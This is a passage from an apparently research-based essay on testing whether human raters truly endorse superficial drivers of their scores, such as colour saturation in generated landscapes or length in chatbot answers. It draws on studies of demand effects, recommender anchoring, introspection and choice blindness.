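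This requires two extra groups and a further debriefing, because the researchers don't really hold both expectations. It also depends on raters believing the instructions. If a rater still thinks the researcher wants lower scores, even the −0.22 will include some compliance.

### When choices break a rule

Decision researchers have faced almost the same problem. People's choices between gambles often break rules that economists consider rational, and researchers want to know whether people regard these violations as mistakes. Telling people about the rule and letting them choose again is close to telling raters about saturation and letting them re-rate.

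Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried this in 1974 with the rule that if two gambles pay the same prize in some situation, changing that prize shouldn't affect which gamble a person prefers. After participants had chosen, Slovic and Tversky gave them arguments for and against their choices, and few changed their minds. The study had only 29 participants and the gambles were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real payoffs in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), and violations of the rule again persisted. So people don't always give way when a researcher argues against their choices, at least when they also hear arguments in favor of them.

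Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people change their rules as well as their choices. They first asked 110 participants, mostly students, which rules they wanted to follow. Accepting a rule meant that it would determine a later decision for them, possibly for real money. They then chose between gambles, and whenever a choice broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the choice and the rule side by side.

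For example, a participant might have three options: a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. She picks the chance of $10. Without the $7 option, she picks the chance of $6. This breaks the rule that removing an option she didn't pick shouldn't change her choice. She could now change either choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of such conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck take the changes as evidence that the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The participants had accepted the rule themselves, so they were not simply deferring to an expert who had told them about it. They could also drop the rule, so the screen did not favour one way of resolving the conflict, though it might still have suggested that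 they should resolve it.

### What control rules can rule out

To check for compliance, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. One of these control rules said that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Participants accepted control rules about 10% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary ones. They were therefore not accepting every rule, whether to please the researchers or to avoid the effort of choosing.

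At the revision stage, when choices conflicted with a control rule that participants had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. The 20% roughly indicates how often people will follow a rule with little to recommend it. Anyone who accepts such a rule may be unusually confused or compliant, so Nielsen and Rehbeck separately analyzed people who had accepted both an ordinary rule and its opposite. These people changed their choices to fit the ordinary rule in 40% of conflicts and the control rule in 19%.

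The result was much weaker online. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version with 500 people and only one ordinary rule, about shared outcomes. Participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with that rule and in the same share of conflicts with its opposite, the control rule. Without the control, the 31% would have looked like good evidence that people were correcting mistakes. This matters for the re-rating test because an analyst who needs hundreds of raters will probably recruit them online.

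Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. For only two of the six rules, the one about removed options and the one about preferring A to C, people changed their choices significantly more often for the ordinary rule than for its opposite. Some of the other comparisons involved very few people, so they don't rule out a difference. Bayle and colleagues then replicated the removed-options result in a preregistered study of 451 people, though the difference was smaller. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more complicated rules. A disclosure about saturation is easier to understand than most of these rules, but one about sentence rhythm might not be.

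Control rules may also create a demand effect. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that an ordinary rule looks more attractive beside an absurd one. They left out the control rules, called the remaining rules "choice assistants", and presented the gambles so that reasons to break a rule, such as avoiding regret, were easier to see. Participants also reviewed all of their relevant choices, including those that broke no rule, so seeing a choice again did not imply that something was wrong with it.

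Acceptance of the four rules ranged from about 40% to 83%, compared with 82% to 90% for the six rules in the earlier laboratory study. About 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that people ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. But they also counted violations of rules that people hadn't accepted at the start, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had excluded. When Herweg and colleagues excluded these too, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. Since several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the difference between the studies was due to removing the control rules.

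### Applying the controls to taste

In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. The decision experiments suggest several ways to improve the re-rating test's design.

The analyst can add balanced arguments to the disclosure, as Slovic and Tversky did. One argument could be that strong colour is part of what makes a landscape exciting, and the other that it can make an ordinary view seem better than it is. Raters would read them in random order. The analyst has to test the arguments on other people first, because pairing a weak argument for saturation with a strong one against it would be worse than giving no arguments. Even well-matched arguments might persuade someone who had never thought about colour before, and her new scores would then partly reflect the arguments.

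Raters should also be able to revise their standard instead of their scores. After the first round, they would say which of several statements they accept, such as "Strong colour alone should not earn a landscape a higher score." A rater whose scores seem to conflict with a statement she accepted would see both after the disclosure. She could then change the scores, drop the statement, do both or neither. A rater who drops the statement about colour has found that she is happy to reward it after all, and a design that only let her change scores would not record that.

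This adds only a few minutes, but the statements draw attention to colour before the disclosure, so some raters should skip them. The conflict is also less clear than in the gambling experiments. Choosing A over B, B over C and C over A breaks a rule by definition, whereas a rater can give vivid landscapes higher scores on average and sincerely say she was rewarding something else in them. Control statements are also harder to write, since "Strong colour should earn a higher score" is a reasonable view. An arbitrary statement about the height of the horizon would be a better control, though it may seem so odd that few raters accept it.

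A different experimenter could run the re-rating without knowing what each rater was told or how she first scored the landscapes. Raters should know this, so that they have less reason to please the person who gave them the disclosure or to look consistent in front of that person. The analyst should also report who ran each session and what results that experimenter expected. Klein and Doyen, in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, found that articles in two psychology journals usually gave little or none of this information.

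In an online study, changing the experimenter would mean running a separate session under another researcher's name. Some raters won't return, and others will have forgotten the disclosure. The group that hears no disclosure needs the same delay. Raters must also consent to the researchers linking the two sessions, and anyone who recognises the landscapes will realise the sessions belong together. A different experimenter also won't stop raters from wanting to please researchers in general.

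Finally, raters can choose a picture to keep. The most useful choice is between two landscapes whose ranking reversed, such as a vivid valley that scored higher in the first round and a muted lake that scored higher in the second. A rater who lowered the valley's score only to please the researcher has a reason to take the valley home, so if she takes the lake, her new scores are more likely to be sincere. Some rankings will reverse through noise alone, so the analyst has to compare raters who heard the disclosure with raters who didn't.

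One choice per person provides little information. If 60% of one group and 50% of another chose the picture they now score higher, a study would need about 385 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Letting each rater make 20 such choices, and sending her a print of the picture she chose in one of them, selected at random, would be more efficient. Nielsen and Rehbeck likewise paid for one randomly selected decision, which gave participants a reason to take all of them seriously.

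Printing and posting hundreds of pictures costs money, and the method doesn't work as well for chatbot answers, which few people would want to keep. People may also choose a print for reasons that have little to do with how good they think it is, such as whether it suits the living room. A rater who now thinks that liking bright colours shows poor taste might hang the muted lake to impress guests, even though she still enjoys the valley more.

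## When disclosure itself changes taste

Even if we rule out compliance, the disclosure may have created a new taste instead of revealing an old one. If a rater who gave a vivid valley a 9 now sincerely gives it a 7, the 7 may reflect only how she will rate landscapes from now on.

### Ratings move towards a predicted rating

Recommender systems often show people a prediction of how they will rate an item. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley et al., 2003) tested how these predictions affect ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Users re-rated films beside a "predicted" rating, which was really their own earlier rating, sometimes moved up or down by a point. Their new ratings tended to move towards the displayed number, whether or not it was accurate. Users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a false disclosure will go unnoticed.

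*Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009), a set of lecture slides, reports that users were about 60% consistent when they re-rated films, and more consistent when they saw an accurate prediction. Showing raters a number can therefore make their taste look steadier than it is, which is another reason to hide their first scores.

The MovieLens users were rating films from memory, so they may have relied on the number because their own impressions had faded. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, looked for the same effect when the experience was fresh. They analysed ratings from 206 people who had just watched the same sitcom episode. Most had read that a recommender system expected them to rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, numbers unrelated to their taste. Among those who saw the prediction before the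 episode, the average rating was 2.78 after the low number and 3.48 after the high one. People who saw no prediction gave it an average of 3.22.

Showing the prediction after the episode had almost the same effect, with averages of 2.88 and 3.43. In the vinegar experiment, by contrast, the information mattered much more if it came before the tasting. This difference suggests that the prediction influenced the scores people chose rather than how funny they had found the episode. When the researchers described the system as an early version whose prediction was tentative, the gap shrank to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

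In a follow-up with 197 people and a working recommender system, average ratings were about the same whether people saw an accurate prediction or none. When the researchers raised or lowered the predictions by 1.5 stars, ratings moved in the same direction. In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the more the researchers had altered a prediction, the further the ratings moved. The correlation between the alteration and the shift in ratings, calculated for each person, averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people hardly responded or even moved the other way.

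Part of the effect seems to arise when people turn a reaction into a score. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested seven ways of displaying predictions that they had raised or lowered by one star. Ratings given after raised and lowered predictions differed with every display, by 0.80 stars for precise numbers, about 0.49 for graphical displays and 0.45 for a simple binary recommendation.

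In the second experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, the gap was 0.79 when people both saw and gave ratings as numbers, and 0.49 to 0.55 when they saw one format and answered in the other. If the prediction had changed only how funny people found the jokes, the format of the answer shouldn't have mattered. The researchers conclude that matching formats contribute to the bias but don't fully explain it.

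All of these studies disclosed predicted scores, not drivers. Someone who reads "you would give this a 4.5" can copy that score, but learning that saturation raises her scores still leaves her to look at the valley and decide. Disclosing a driver could have a much smaller effect or work quite differently.

The sample disclosure for landscapes gives the gap between muted and vivid pictures as about 1.6 points, and a rater might take 1.6 points off the vivid ones because she remembers that number. The analyst can check for this by giving some raters a version without numbers, or by having them choose between pairs of pictures instead of scoring them. The disclosure also shouldn't mention how other people scored a particular picture. In *Effects of Personalized Recommendations Versus Aggregate Ratings on Post-Consumption Preference Responses*, Adomavicius and colleagues found that other customers'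 average ratings biased people's own ratings about as much as personalized predictions of their ratings did.

### Thinking about reasons can change a preference

A disclosure also makes people think about why they like something, and this may change what they like. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the students' rankings correlated with those of trained experts at 0.55 if they hadn't written down their reasons, and at 0.11 if they had.

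Wilson and Schooler also asked 243 students about courses they might take. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, and so did those who evaluated every attribute of every course. Considering so many attributes seemed to make the courses look more alike. Telling raters about a dozen features at once might likewise narrow the range of their scores, which would shrink every driver weight.

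Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't obviously a mistake, as Wilson acknowledged in a later paper. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore measured whether people were happy with what they chose. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half of the women described what they liked or disliked about each poster, and the rest wrote about their degree and career plans. They all rated the posters on a nine-point scale and then picked one to take home.

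The women who had given reasons rated the art posters about a point lower than the others did, and the humorous ones about 1.6 points higher. Of those who had given reasons, 64% took an art poster, compared with 95% of the others. About 25 days later, a researcher phoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a combined standardised scale, satisfaction averaged −0.26 among those who had given reasons and 0.26 among those who had not.

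Wilson and colleagues think that people can't fully explain why they like a picture, so they give whatever reasons are easy to put into words. Someone who enjoys a Monet may write that haystacks are dull. She then adopts the opinion her reasons imply, at least for a while. Once the poster she chose is on her wall, she stops analysing it, goes back to her usual way of judging pictures, and regrets her choice.

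The reasons the women wrote fit this explanation. About twice as many were for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although women who gave no reasons clearly preferred the art. The more favourable a woman's reasons were, the higher her later ratings tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.93.

Women who gave reasons and still took an art poster were less satisfied, on average, than women who took one without giving reasons (−0.10 compared with 0.23). This result fits less well with the idea that regret comes from choosing the wrong kind of poster, which predicts that the two groups would be equally satisfied. Giving reasons may have led some women to choose the Van Gogh over a Monet they would have liked more, or the difference may be chance. Only eight women in the reasons group took a humorous poster, and the researchers reached just six of them, so there is too little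 data to tell much about who regretted what.

The MIT Press Reader raises other doubts about the jam study. Students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected someone to check for consistency. Most also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so their memories of the taste may have faded. In an early version, five students explained each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to support a conclusion.

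The poster study deals with some of this. The experimenter threw away the written reasons, and the women rated and chose posters in private. The posters were rolled up to hide which one each woman had taken. The women could still have wanted to seem consistent to themselves. The two papers share authors, and the jam and poster experiments each had fewer than 50 participants, so how much to rely on them should depend heavily on independent replications.

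### What this means for a disclosure

Unlike in these experiments, the analyst supplies the reason and has evidence for it, so a disclosure should mislead people less than reasons they make up on the spot. But the features an analyst can measure and name tend to be easy to put into words. A rater who starts inspecting the colour of every sky may stop responding to the sense of space that made her like landscapes.

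The poster study also shows a weakness in letting raters choose a picture to keep. That choice helps detect people who lower a score only to please the researcher. But the women in Virginia weren't pretending when they took home posters they had rated highly a few minutes earlier, and many were still disappointed within a month. A rater who takes the muted lake home straight after the disclosure may be just as sincere and regret it too.

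The questions in the re-rating test can cause this problem too. Asking people to explain their scores before the disclosure is almost exactly what Wilson and colleagues did. Asking them whether saturation is an acceptable reason for a high score, just before they re-rate, also invites them to build an argument. The analyst can measure the effect of the early questions by comparing raters who answer them with raters who skip them, and the effect of the later question by having a random half of the raters re-rate before answering it.

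### Could the new taste be better?

Wilson and colleagues concede that an attitude people reach by analysing their reasons might be more informed and less impulsive than the one it replaced. Learning to notice effects that are easy to produce is a large part of educating one's taste. A filmgoer may cry at every swelling violin until a friend points out how often directors use them, and after that she cries only when the scene is better. Few people would say her friend had damaged her taste. Saturation seems like the same sort of effect, since a generator can add it to any landscape, however dull.

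There is some evidence that training makes taste harder to disturb. Wilson and colleagues divided the women by how many art courses they had taken. Among those with fewer courses, satisfaction averaged 0.21 for women who weren't asked for reasons and −0.54 for women who were. Among those with more courses, the averages were 0.14 and −0.02. The better-trained women also gave more consistent reasons for their opinions of the art posters. The course data covered only 35 women, the difference between the groups' responses was not significant on the standard test, and people who sign up for art courses may differ in other ways. But if the pattern is real, reading a paragraph about saturation could disturb a rater's taste without training it.

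If raters come to prefer landscapes that don't depend on strong colour, and are glad of the change, the education argument gives a developer good reason to train the next generator on their new ratings. But it doesn't show that their old ratings were wrong. A child who loves very sweet drinks really does enjoy them, even if she can't stand them at thirty.

Disclosure may also put people off a feature just by drawing attention to it, which can look as if they have learnt something about their taste. Someone who is told that every landscape she likes has its horizon at the same height may find this tiresome whether or not it's true. The false-disclosure group helps test for this effect. If people who hear the false statement about horizons turn against high horizons as strongly and for as long as people told about saturation turn against saturation, then pointing out a feature is enough to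 spoil it, and the raters needn't have learnt anything about their own taste.

### Preferences that people build as they answer

Asking what the rater liked all along assumes that she had an opinion before anyone asked. Kanwal and Tran cast doubt on this by arguing that people often build preferences while answering. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) interpret their results this way in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, treating the displayed rating as an anchor for a preference that the viewer is constructing. On this view, the rater built her 9 from the valley's colour and mood, and perhaps from the dull pictures just before it, and her 7 from similar material plus a sentence about saturation. There may be no fact about which rating was her real opinion.

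That would make it impossible to say whether the generator had fooled her, but the evidence for constructed preferences doesn't support so strong a claim. In the sitcom experiment, the high and low predictions were three stars apart and the ratings were 0.70 apart, so each extra star in the prediction moved the rating by about 0.23. Viewers mostly rated the episode as they otherwise would have, even though they had reason to trust the prediction they saw.

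Even if preferences are partly constructed, the analyst can still ask which preference the rater keeps forming without being prompted. If a distaste for saturation disappears within a month, it gives a developer little reason to distrust her first ratings. A lasting distaste is harder to interpret, because she may have had it before the disclosure or developed it as a result.

### Designs that separate an old taste from a new one

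The simplest addition is a third round of ratings about a month later, with no mention of saturation. In the worked example, both groups began with an average weight of 0.60 on saturation, and the true disclosure had an effect of −0.26. Suppose that a month later the weights are 0.50 with the disclosure and 0.56 without it. The effect is then:

(0.50 − 0.60) − (0.56 − 0.60) = −0.06

Less than a quarter of the effect is left. With the standard errors assumed before, the 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.05, so the study could not rule out that as much as two-thirds of the effect remained. The delayed round therefore needs many raters, especially because some will drop out.

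A revision can also fade because people forget the disclosure. Someone may go back to rating vivid pictures higher and still wish she didn't. The analyst can show her the rankings from all three rounds, unlabelled, and ask which she would stand by. Reminding her about saturation first would be a mistake, because it might produce the same temporary change again.

A lasting change also doesn't show that the taste was there from the start, because even false feedback about people's own choices can change what they later prefer. To learn whether a dislike of strong colour existed before the disclosure, the analyst has to look at people who never heard it.

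One way is to give each rater a picture as computer wallpaper. The analyst makes a vivid and a muted version of the same landscape and randomly assigns one to each rater. Only half of the raters have heard the true disclosure. A month later, a different researcher asks them the questions from the poster study, such as whether they still have the picture and how much they like it. Random assignment avoids a problem in Wilson and colleagues' study, where people who chose different posters may also have differed in other ways.

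Suppose that raters' first scores favoured vivid landscapes. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Measure | They never valued saturation | The disclosure gave them a lasting new taste | The disclosure changed their taste briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on saturation a month after disclosure | Still low | Still low | Close to its first level |
| Later choices without a prompt, after disclosure | No preference for vivid pictures | No preference for vivid pictures | Vivid pictures again |
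| Satisfaction after a month, with disclosure | No higher with the vivid version | No higher with the vivid version | Higher with the vivid version |
| Satisfaction after a month, without disclosure | No higher with the vivid version | Higher with the vivid version | Higher with the vivid version |

Only the last row distinguishes a taste people already had from a lasting one the disclosure gave them. If people who know nothing about the analysis are no happier with the vivid version after a month, their high scores for vivid pictures were a poor guide to what they would enjoy, and the disclosure may just have made people aware of this. If they still like the vivid version, it's hard to argue that they never really liked it.

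The wallpaper test needs a fairly large sample. If the vivid version raises satisfaction by half a standard deviation among people who heard nothing and not at all among the others, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 125 people in each of the four groups, or 500 in total.

For the unprompted choices, the analyst could wait a few weeks and then ask raters to pick a landscape for something unrelated, such as a calendar. The options should be new pictures that vary in saturation. This uses no rating scale, so it also avoids the effects of displayed numbers.

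New pictures can also help show whether a lasting change is an improvement. The analyst edits each scene to several levels of saturation and asks a separate group how well the colour suits it. A rater who has only learned a rule against strong colour will mark down a strongly coloured tropical beach as much as a strongly coloured winter fog. A rater whose judgment has improved might not mark down the beach, and might also start to notice similar tricks that nobody mentioned, such as exaggerated contrast.

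How much weight to put on satisfaction after a month depends on what people use the pictures for. Someone may tire of a vivid wallpaper because she sees it every day, and that wouldn't make her first impression a mistake. People look at many generated images once and never open them again. If a user wanted a picture of a valley to brighten a single slide, her pleasure at first sight may be all that matters.

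## When raters endorse a superficial driver

Some raters will learn that saturation has been raising their scores and say they are happy with that. If they mean it, the generator has been giving them something they like, and the developer has little reason to tone down the colours. But people are good at finding reasons for what they have already done, so a rater who says "I've always liked bright pictures" may only be justifying their earlier scores.

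### Why a superficial driver can be a good reason

People know only part of what drives their judgments, so a superficial driver may be a reason they think a work is good even if few of them would name it. Henri Matisse and the other Fauves built a movement on intense colour, which many critics in 1905 thought garish. Many readers value brevity for its own sake. An analyst who treats composition as a serious reason and saturation as a superficial one may only be expressing their own taste.

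In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume allowed that even the crudest painting has a lustre of colour that counts as a beauty, but he thought that only people who hadn't seen much better would admire it greatly. He held that the best judges notice fine detail, are well practised, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. If he is right, an endorsement of saturation should count for more from someone who has spent time with good muted landscapes as well as vivid ones. But Hume also accepted that people's tastes can differ without anyone being mistaken. He gave the example of a man whose favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Experienced viewers may differ about colour in the same way.

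The philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that qualities such as delicacy and garishness depend on plain features such as colour and line. A picture may be delicate because its colours are pale. But no list of plain features guarantees the quality, and the same pale colours could make another picture insipid. A rater who says that strong colour makes a valley look exuberant has therefore given a good aesthetic reason, even though the analyst measured only saturation. She might reject the same reason for a winter fog. So the analyst should ask what the colour does in particular pictures, as well as whether saturation is acceptable in general.

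Endorsement may matter even if the rater can't justify her taste. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined two addicts who both take the drug, one who hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him, and another who is glad to have it. Two raters with the same weight of 0.8 on saturation could differ in the same way. On Frankfurt's view, the preference belongs more fully to the rater who is glad of it, whether or not she can say what is good about bright colour.

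Some raters will have no view about what should drive their scores. The analyst should let them say so, because if they had to either endorse or disown a driver, many of them would be counted as endorsing it.

Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have any special authority. If seeing vivid images for months has made someone both like saturated colors and approve of liking them, her approval may be weak evidence that the generator served her well.

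### Approving a profile that predicts no better

The film and moral-dilemma experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues are the most direct evidence on how people respond to statements about their own preferences. Before recruiting participants, the researchers had a language model list reasons for choosing one film over another and condense them into ten qualities, such as emotional depth, humour and visual spectacle. They did the same for the dilemmas, with qualities such as moral integrity, privacy and efficiency.

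The language model also described the sort of person who would prefer each end of each scale, and usually made both sound respectable. In a similar list for chatbot answers, wordy answers suit people who prefer depth, and concise ones suit people who value their time. If either end of a scale can be described flatteringly, the fact that a rater can find a flattering description of her own driver is weak evidence that she had it in mind when she gave her ratings.

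Each participant made 20 choices after a short practice. In the film study, they chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. One group only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups also saw three statements about the qualities that most separated the two films. Someone who picked *The Color Purple* over the spoof *Meet the Spartans* might have read that they love emotional depth. One of these two groups could affirm or remove each statement, and the other could move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

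The researchers then estimated each person's weights, θ, by making this total as small as possible:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ̄ stands for the weights implied by the person's responses to the statements. The λ term discourages extreme weights, and μ controls how strongly the responses pull the estimate towards θ̄. When μ is zero, only the choices count. Participants who had given feedback saw two profiles of themselves, one that used it and one that didn't, and rated which felt more accurate on a six-point scale. In the results below, positive preferences favour the profile with feedback, and accuracy is in percentage points:

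| Study and feedback | Change in accuracy, settings tuned afterwards | Change in accuracy, settings used live | Preference for profile with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

For films, affirming or removing statements did not improve prediction. The change was −0.7 points, and the reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +1, so a large gain is unlikely. However, the researchers tuned the settings behind that figure after the experiment. The profiles participants compared used the live settings, under which the change for films was +0.1 points. With those settings, only the 1.8-point gain on dilemmas was statistically significant, yet all four groups preferred the profile with feedback.

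One explanation is that participants recognised their own answers. The live settings pulled the profile strongly towards what they had said a few minutes earlier, so they could have found it more accurate simply because it matched those answers. Similarly, a rater who endorses saturation and later approves of a profile that describes her as a lover of colour may only be recognising her earlier answer.

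People's feedback did contain information about their preferences. Adding it made the model considerably more accurate when the model had seen only a few choices. The advantage shrank as choices accumulated, and after 20 the model had already learnt most of that information from the choices themselves. A profile can also be true without improving predictions, since someone who loves historical dramas may still want a comedy on a given night.

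The experiments don't show how often people would have affirmed a quality that had nothing to do with their choices, which is the most important comparison for interpreting their endorsements. Every statement followed from a choice the participant had just made, and the researchers never included statements they knew to be false.

### Defending choices they never made

Research on choice blindness suggests that raters could endorse a superficial driver quite often. In the original 2005 experiment, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. They then explained each choice while looking at the photograph, but on some trials the experimenter had used a card trick to swap in the face they had rejected. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) reports that most swaps went unnoticed. Some participants explained their choice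 by pointing to details, such as earrings, that the face they had originally chosen didn't have.

Participants in the 2005 study noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time. Johansson and Hall later ran a tasting stall in a supermarket, using jars with hidden compartments, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps between jams or teas. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed fewer than half. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the version closest to chatbot training. In it, 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and sometimes had to justify the one they had rejected. They noticed 9.0% of 200 swaps.

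*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that comparisons found no significant difference in certainty, specificity or emotion between the reasons people gave for swapped choices and for genuine ones. This doesn't prove that people also invent their reasons for genuine choices, because an honest explanation and an invented one can use the same words. *Aligning to Illusions* also describes people who didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original answer, so some of their original preference had survived.

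Accepting a swap can change what people choose next. When Johansson and colleagues showed the same pairs of faces again, participants chose their original pick again 93% of the time if there had been no swap and 56% of the time if there had been one. Since 56% is close to chance, the swap seems to have mostly erased the original preference without creating an equally strong new one. In an experiment on hypothetical gambles, participants could confirm or reject each of their earlier choices, some of which the researchers had reversed. Few noticed the reversals, and participants were as satisfied with the reversed choices as with their own.

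People may notice a swap and not report it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the face experiment on a computer with 32 people, who reported 16.9% of the swaps at the time. But by the time they had answered a general question about problems with the task, 75% of participants had mentioned a swap at least once. Some of those late reports may be guesses. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports a similar pattern in adolescents. About 10% detected the change immediately, and more than half said afterwards that they had detected it.

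Another objection is that people forget what they chose. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* rejects forgetting as a full explanation. Its 88 participants detected 40.5% of the changes to their ratings, far more than in the face studies, so the detection rate depends on the task.

People may also care little about a stranger's face, so Johansson and Hall tested stronger opinions by secretly reversing people's answers to a political questionnaire shortly before the 2010 Swedish election. Participants noticed about 20% of the changed answers, and 10% of participants switched their voting intention from one coalition to the other. The chapter compares these intentions only with the participants' earlier ones, so some of the switching may be due to ordinary inconsistency.

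Raters who hear a true disclosure are in a better position than these participants, because nobody is lying to them about what they chose. Choice blindness doesn't show that their endorsements are false, but an analyst should give little weight to a fluent defence of saturation, since people can defend the opposite of their own preference just as fluently.

### How to test an endorsement

A better way to judge an endorsement is to look for something that would come out differently if the rater didn't mean it. The false-disclosure group provides one such check. Suppose that 70% of raters endorse saturation after a true disclosure and 40% endorse horizon height after a false one. If the 40% would have endorsed anything they heard, then among everyone else, the share who endorse saturation in particular is:

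(0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

Passing this test shows that raters are not just agreeing with the researcher. But the comparison isn't quite fair. Liking strong colour sounds more reasonable than liking high horizons, so raters might endorse saturation more often even if both disclosures were false.

In a stricter version, the analyst keeps the feature but reverses the direction, telling some raters who favour vivid pictures that they tend to favour muted ones. If 70% of raters who hear the truth endorse it, and 65% of those who hear the reverse endorse that, their endorsements are almost no evidence about their own taste. With 180 raters in each group, a study would have about an 84% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 55%. The analyst should also ask whether raters believe the statement, because someone can think a love of muted colour would be an acceptable reason and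 still deny that it is hers. As with any false disclosure, the analyst must debrief the misled raters individually.

Asking again a month later checks whether an endorsement lasts. Taya and colleagues had 25 participants rate the faces again about two weeks after the experiment. On the first day, the average gap in ratings between the chosen and rejected face was 0.68 standard deviations when participants had only made a choice, 0.38 when they had explained the swapped face, and 0.91 when they had explained their real choice. Two weeks later, all three gaps were between 0.54 and 0.58. Explaining even a genuine preference had temporarily strengthened it, so asking a rater to defend saturation could briefly make her fonder of it.

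Some agreement would occur by chance. If each rater had a 70% chance of endorsing saturation each time, 58% would give the same answer in both months. Agreement well above 58% suggests individuals have settled views, although some people will just remember what they said. It doesn't show that they held those views before the disclosure.

The analyst can test how much an endorsement matters to a rater by offering money to act against it. Each rater might receive a month of new landscapes, in vivid colour by default, and be offered a random amount, from nothing to a few dollars, to switch to muted ones. A rater who endorses saturation should turn down at least the small offers, while one who disowns it should switch even when offered nothing. If both groups respond alike, their statements didn't reflect what they prefer.

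Paying to keep something shows how strongly a person wants it, but not whether they endorse wanting it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would pay for his drug even though he wishes he didn't want it. The decision should therefore be about future pictures and made with no vivid landscape on the screen. Someone who wishes colour influenced her less can then choose muted pictures before she is tempted by another bright sky.

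The most specific test is a choice between items that differ only in the driver. For each of 20 landscapes, the rater sees a muted and a vivid version, knows that nothing else differs, and picks the one she thinks is better. A person choosing at random would pick the vivid version 15 or more times only about 2% of the time, so a rater who does so prefers vivid colour itself, rather than the sunsets that often come with it. If she picks it less often, the contrast with the muted version may be the reason, and letting her set the saturation with a slider would reduce this problem.

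For chatbot answers, the pair would be a padded and a condensed version of the same answer. A rater who endorses length but then picks the condensed version was probably endorsing the detail that long answers usually contain. The analyst should record that the rater values detail, because a developer who took her response as approval of length might train a chatbot to ramble.

Someone who passes all these tests has a settled liking for strong colour and knowingly acts on it. Hume would still ask whether she has seen enough good muted landscapes, and Watson's objection still applies if she got the taste from the generator.

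### Building reflection into the ratings

Developers could also ask people to reflect before they give the judgments that train a system. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this through conversation. A participant looks at a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour and comments on each. A language model then lists features the participant may be relying on and others to consider. The participant responds, and can go back and revise the comments. Next, the participant answers a question about the example that the system classifies with the least confidence. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to predict how the participant would judge new examples.

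The language model's guess about features resembles a disclosure, but nobody checks whether it is true. The model bases the guess on only a handful of comments, so it could easily tell someone something false by accident and then record their endorsement of it.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent in a simple apple-picking game behaved respectfully. The system predicted their judgments with a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. Guessing would give 50%. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the figures were 65% and 53%. With so few people, the 95% interval for that gain ran from 4 to 27 percentage points. Reflection didn't make up for a lack of data, since a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's decisions about the car reached 79%.

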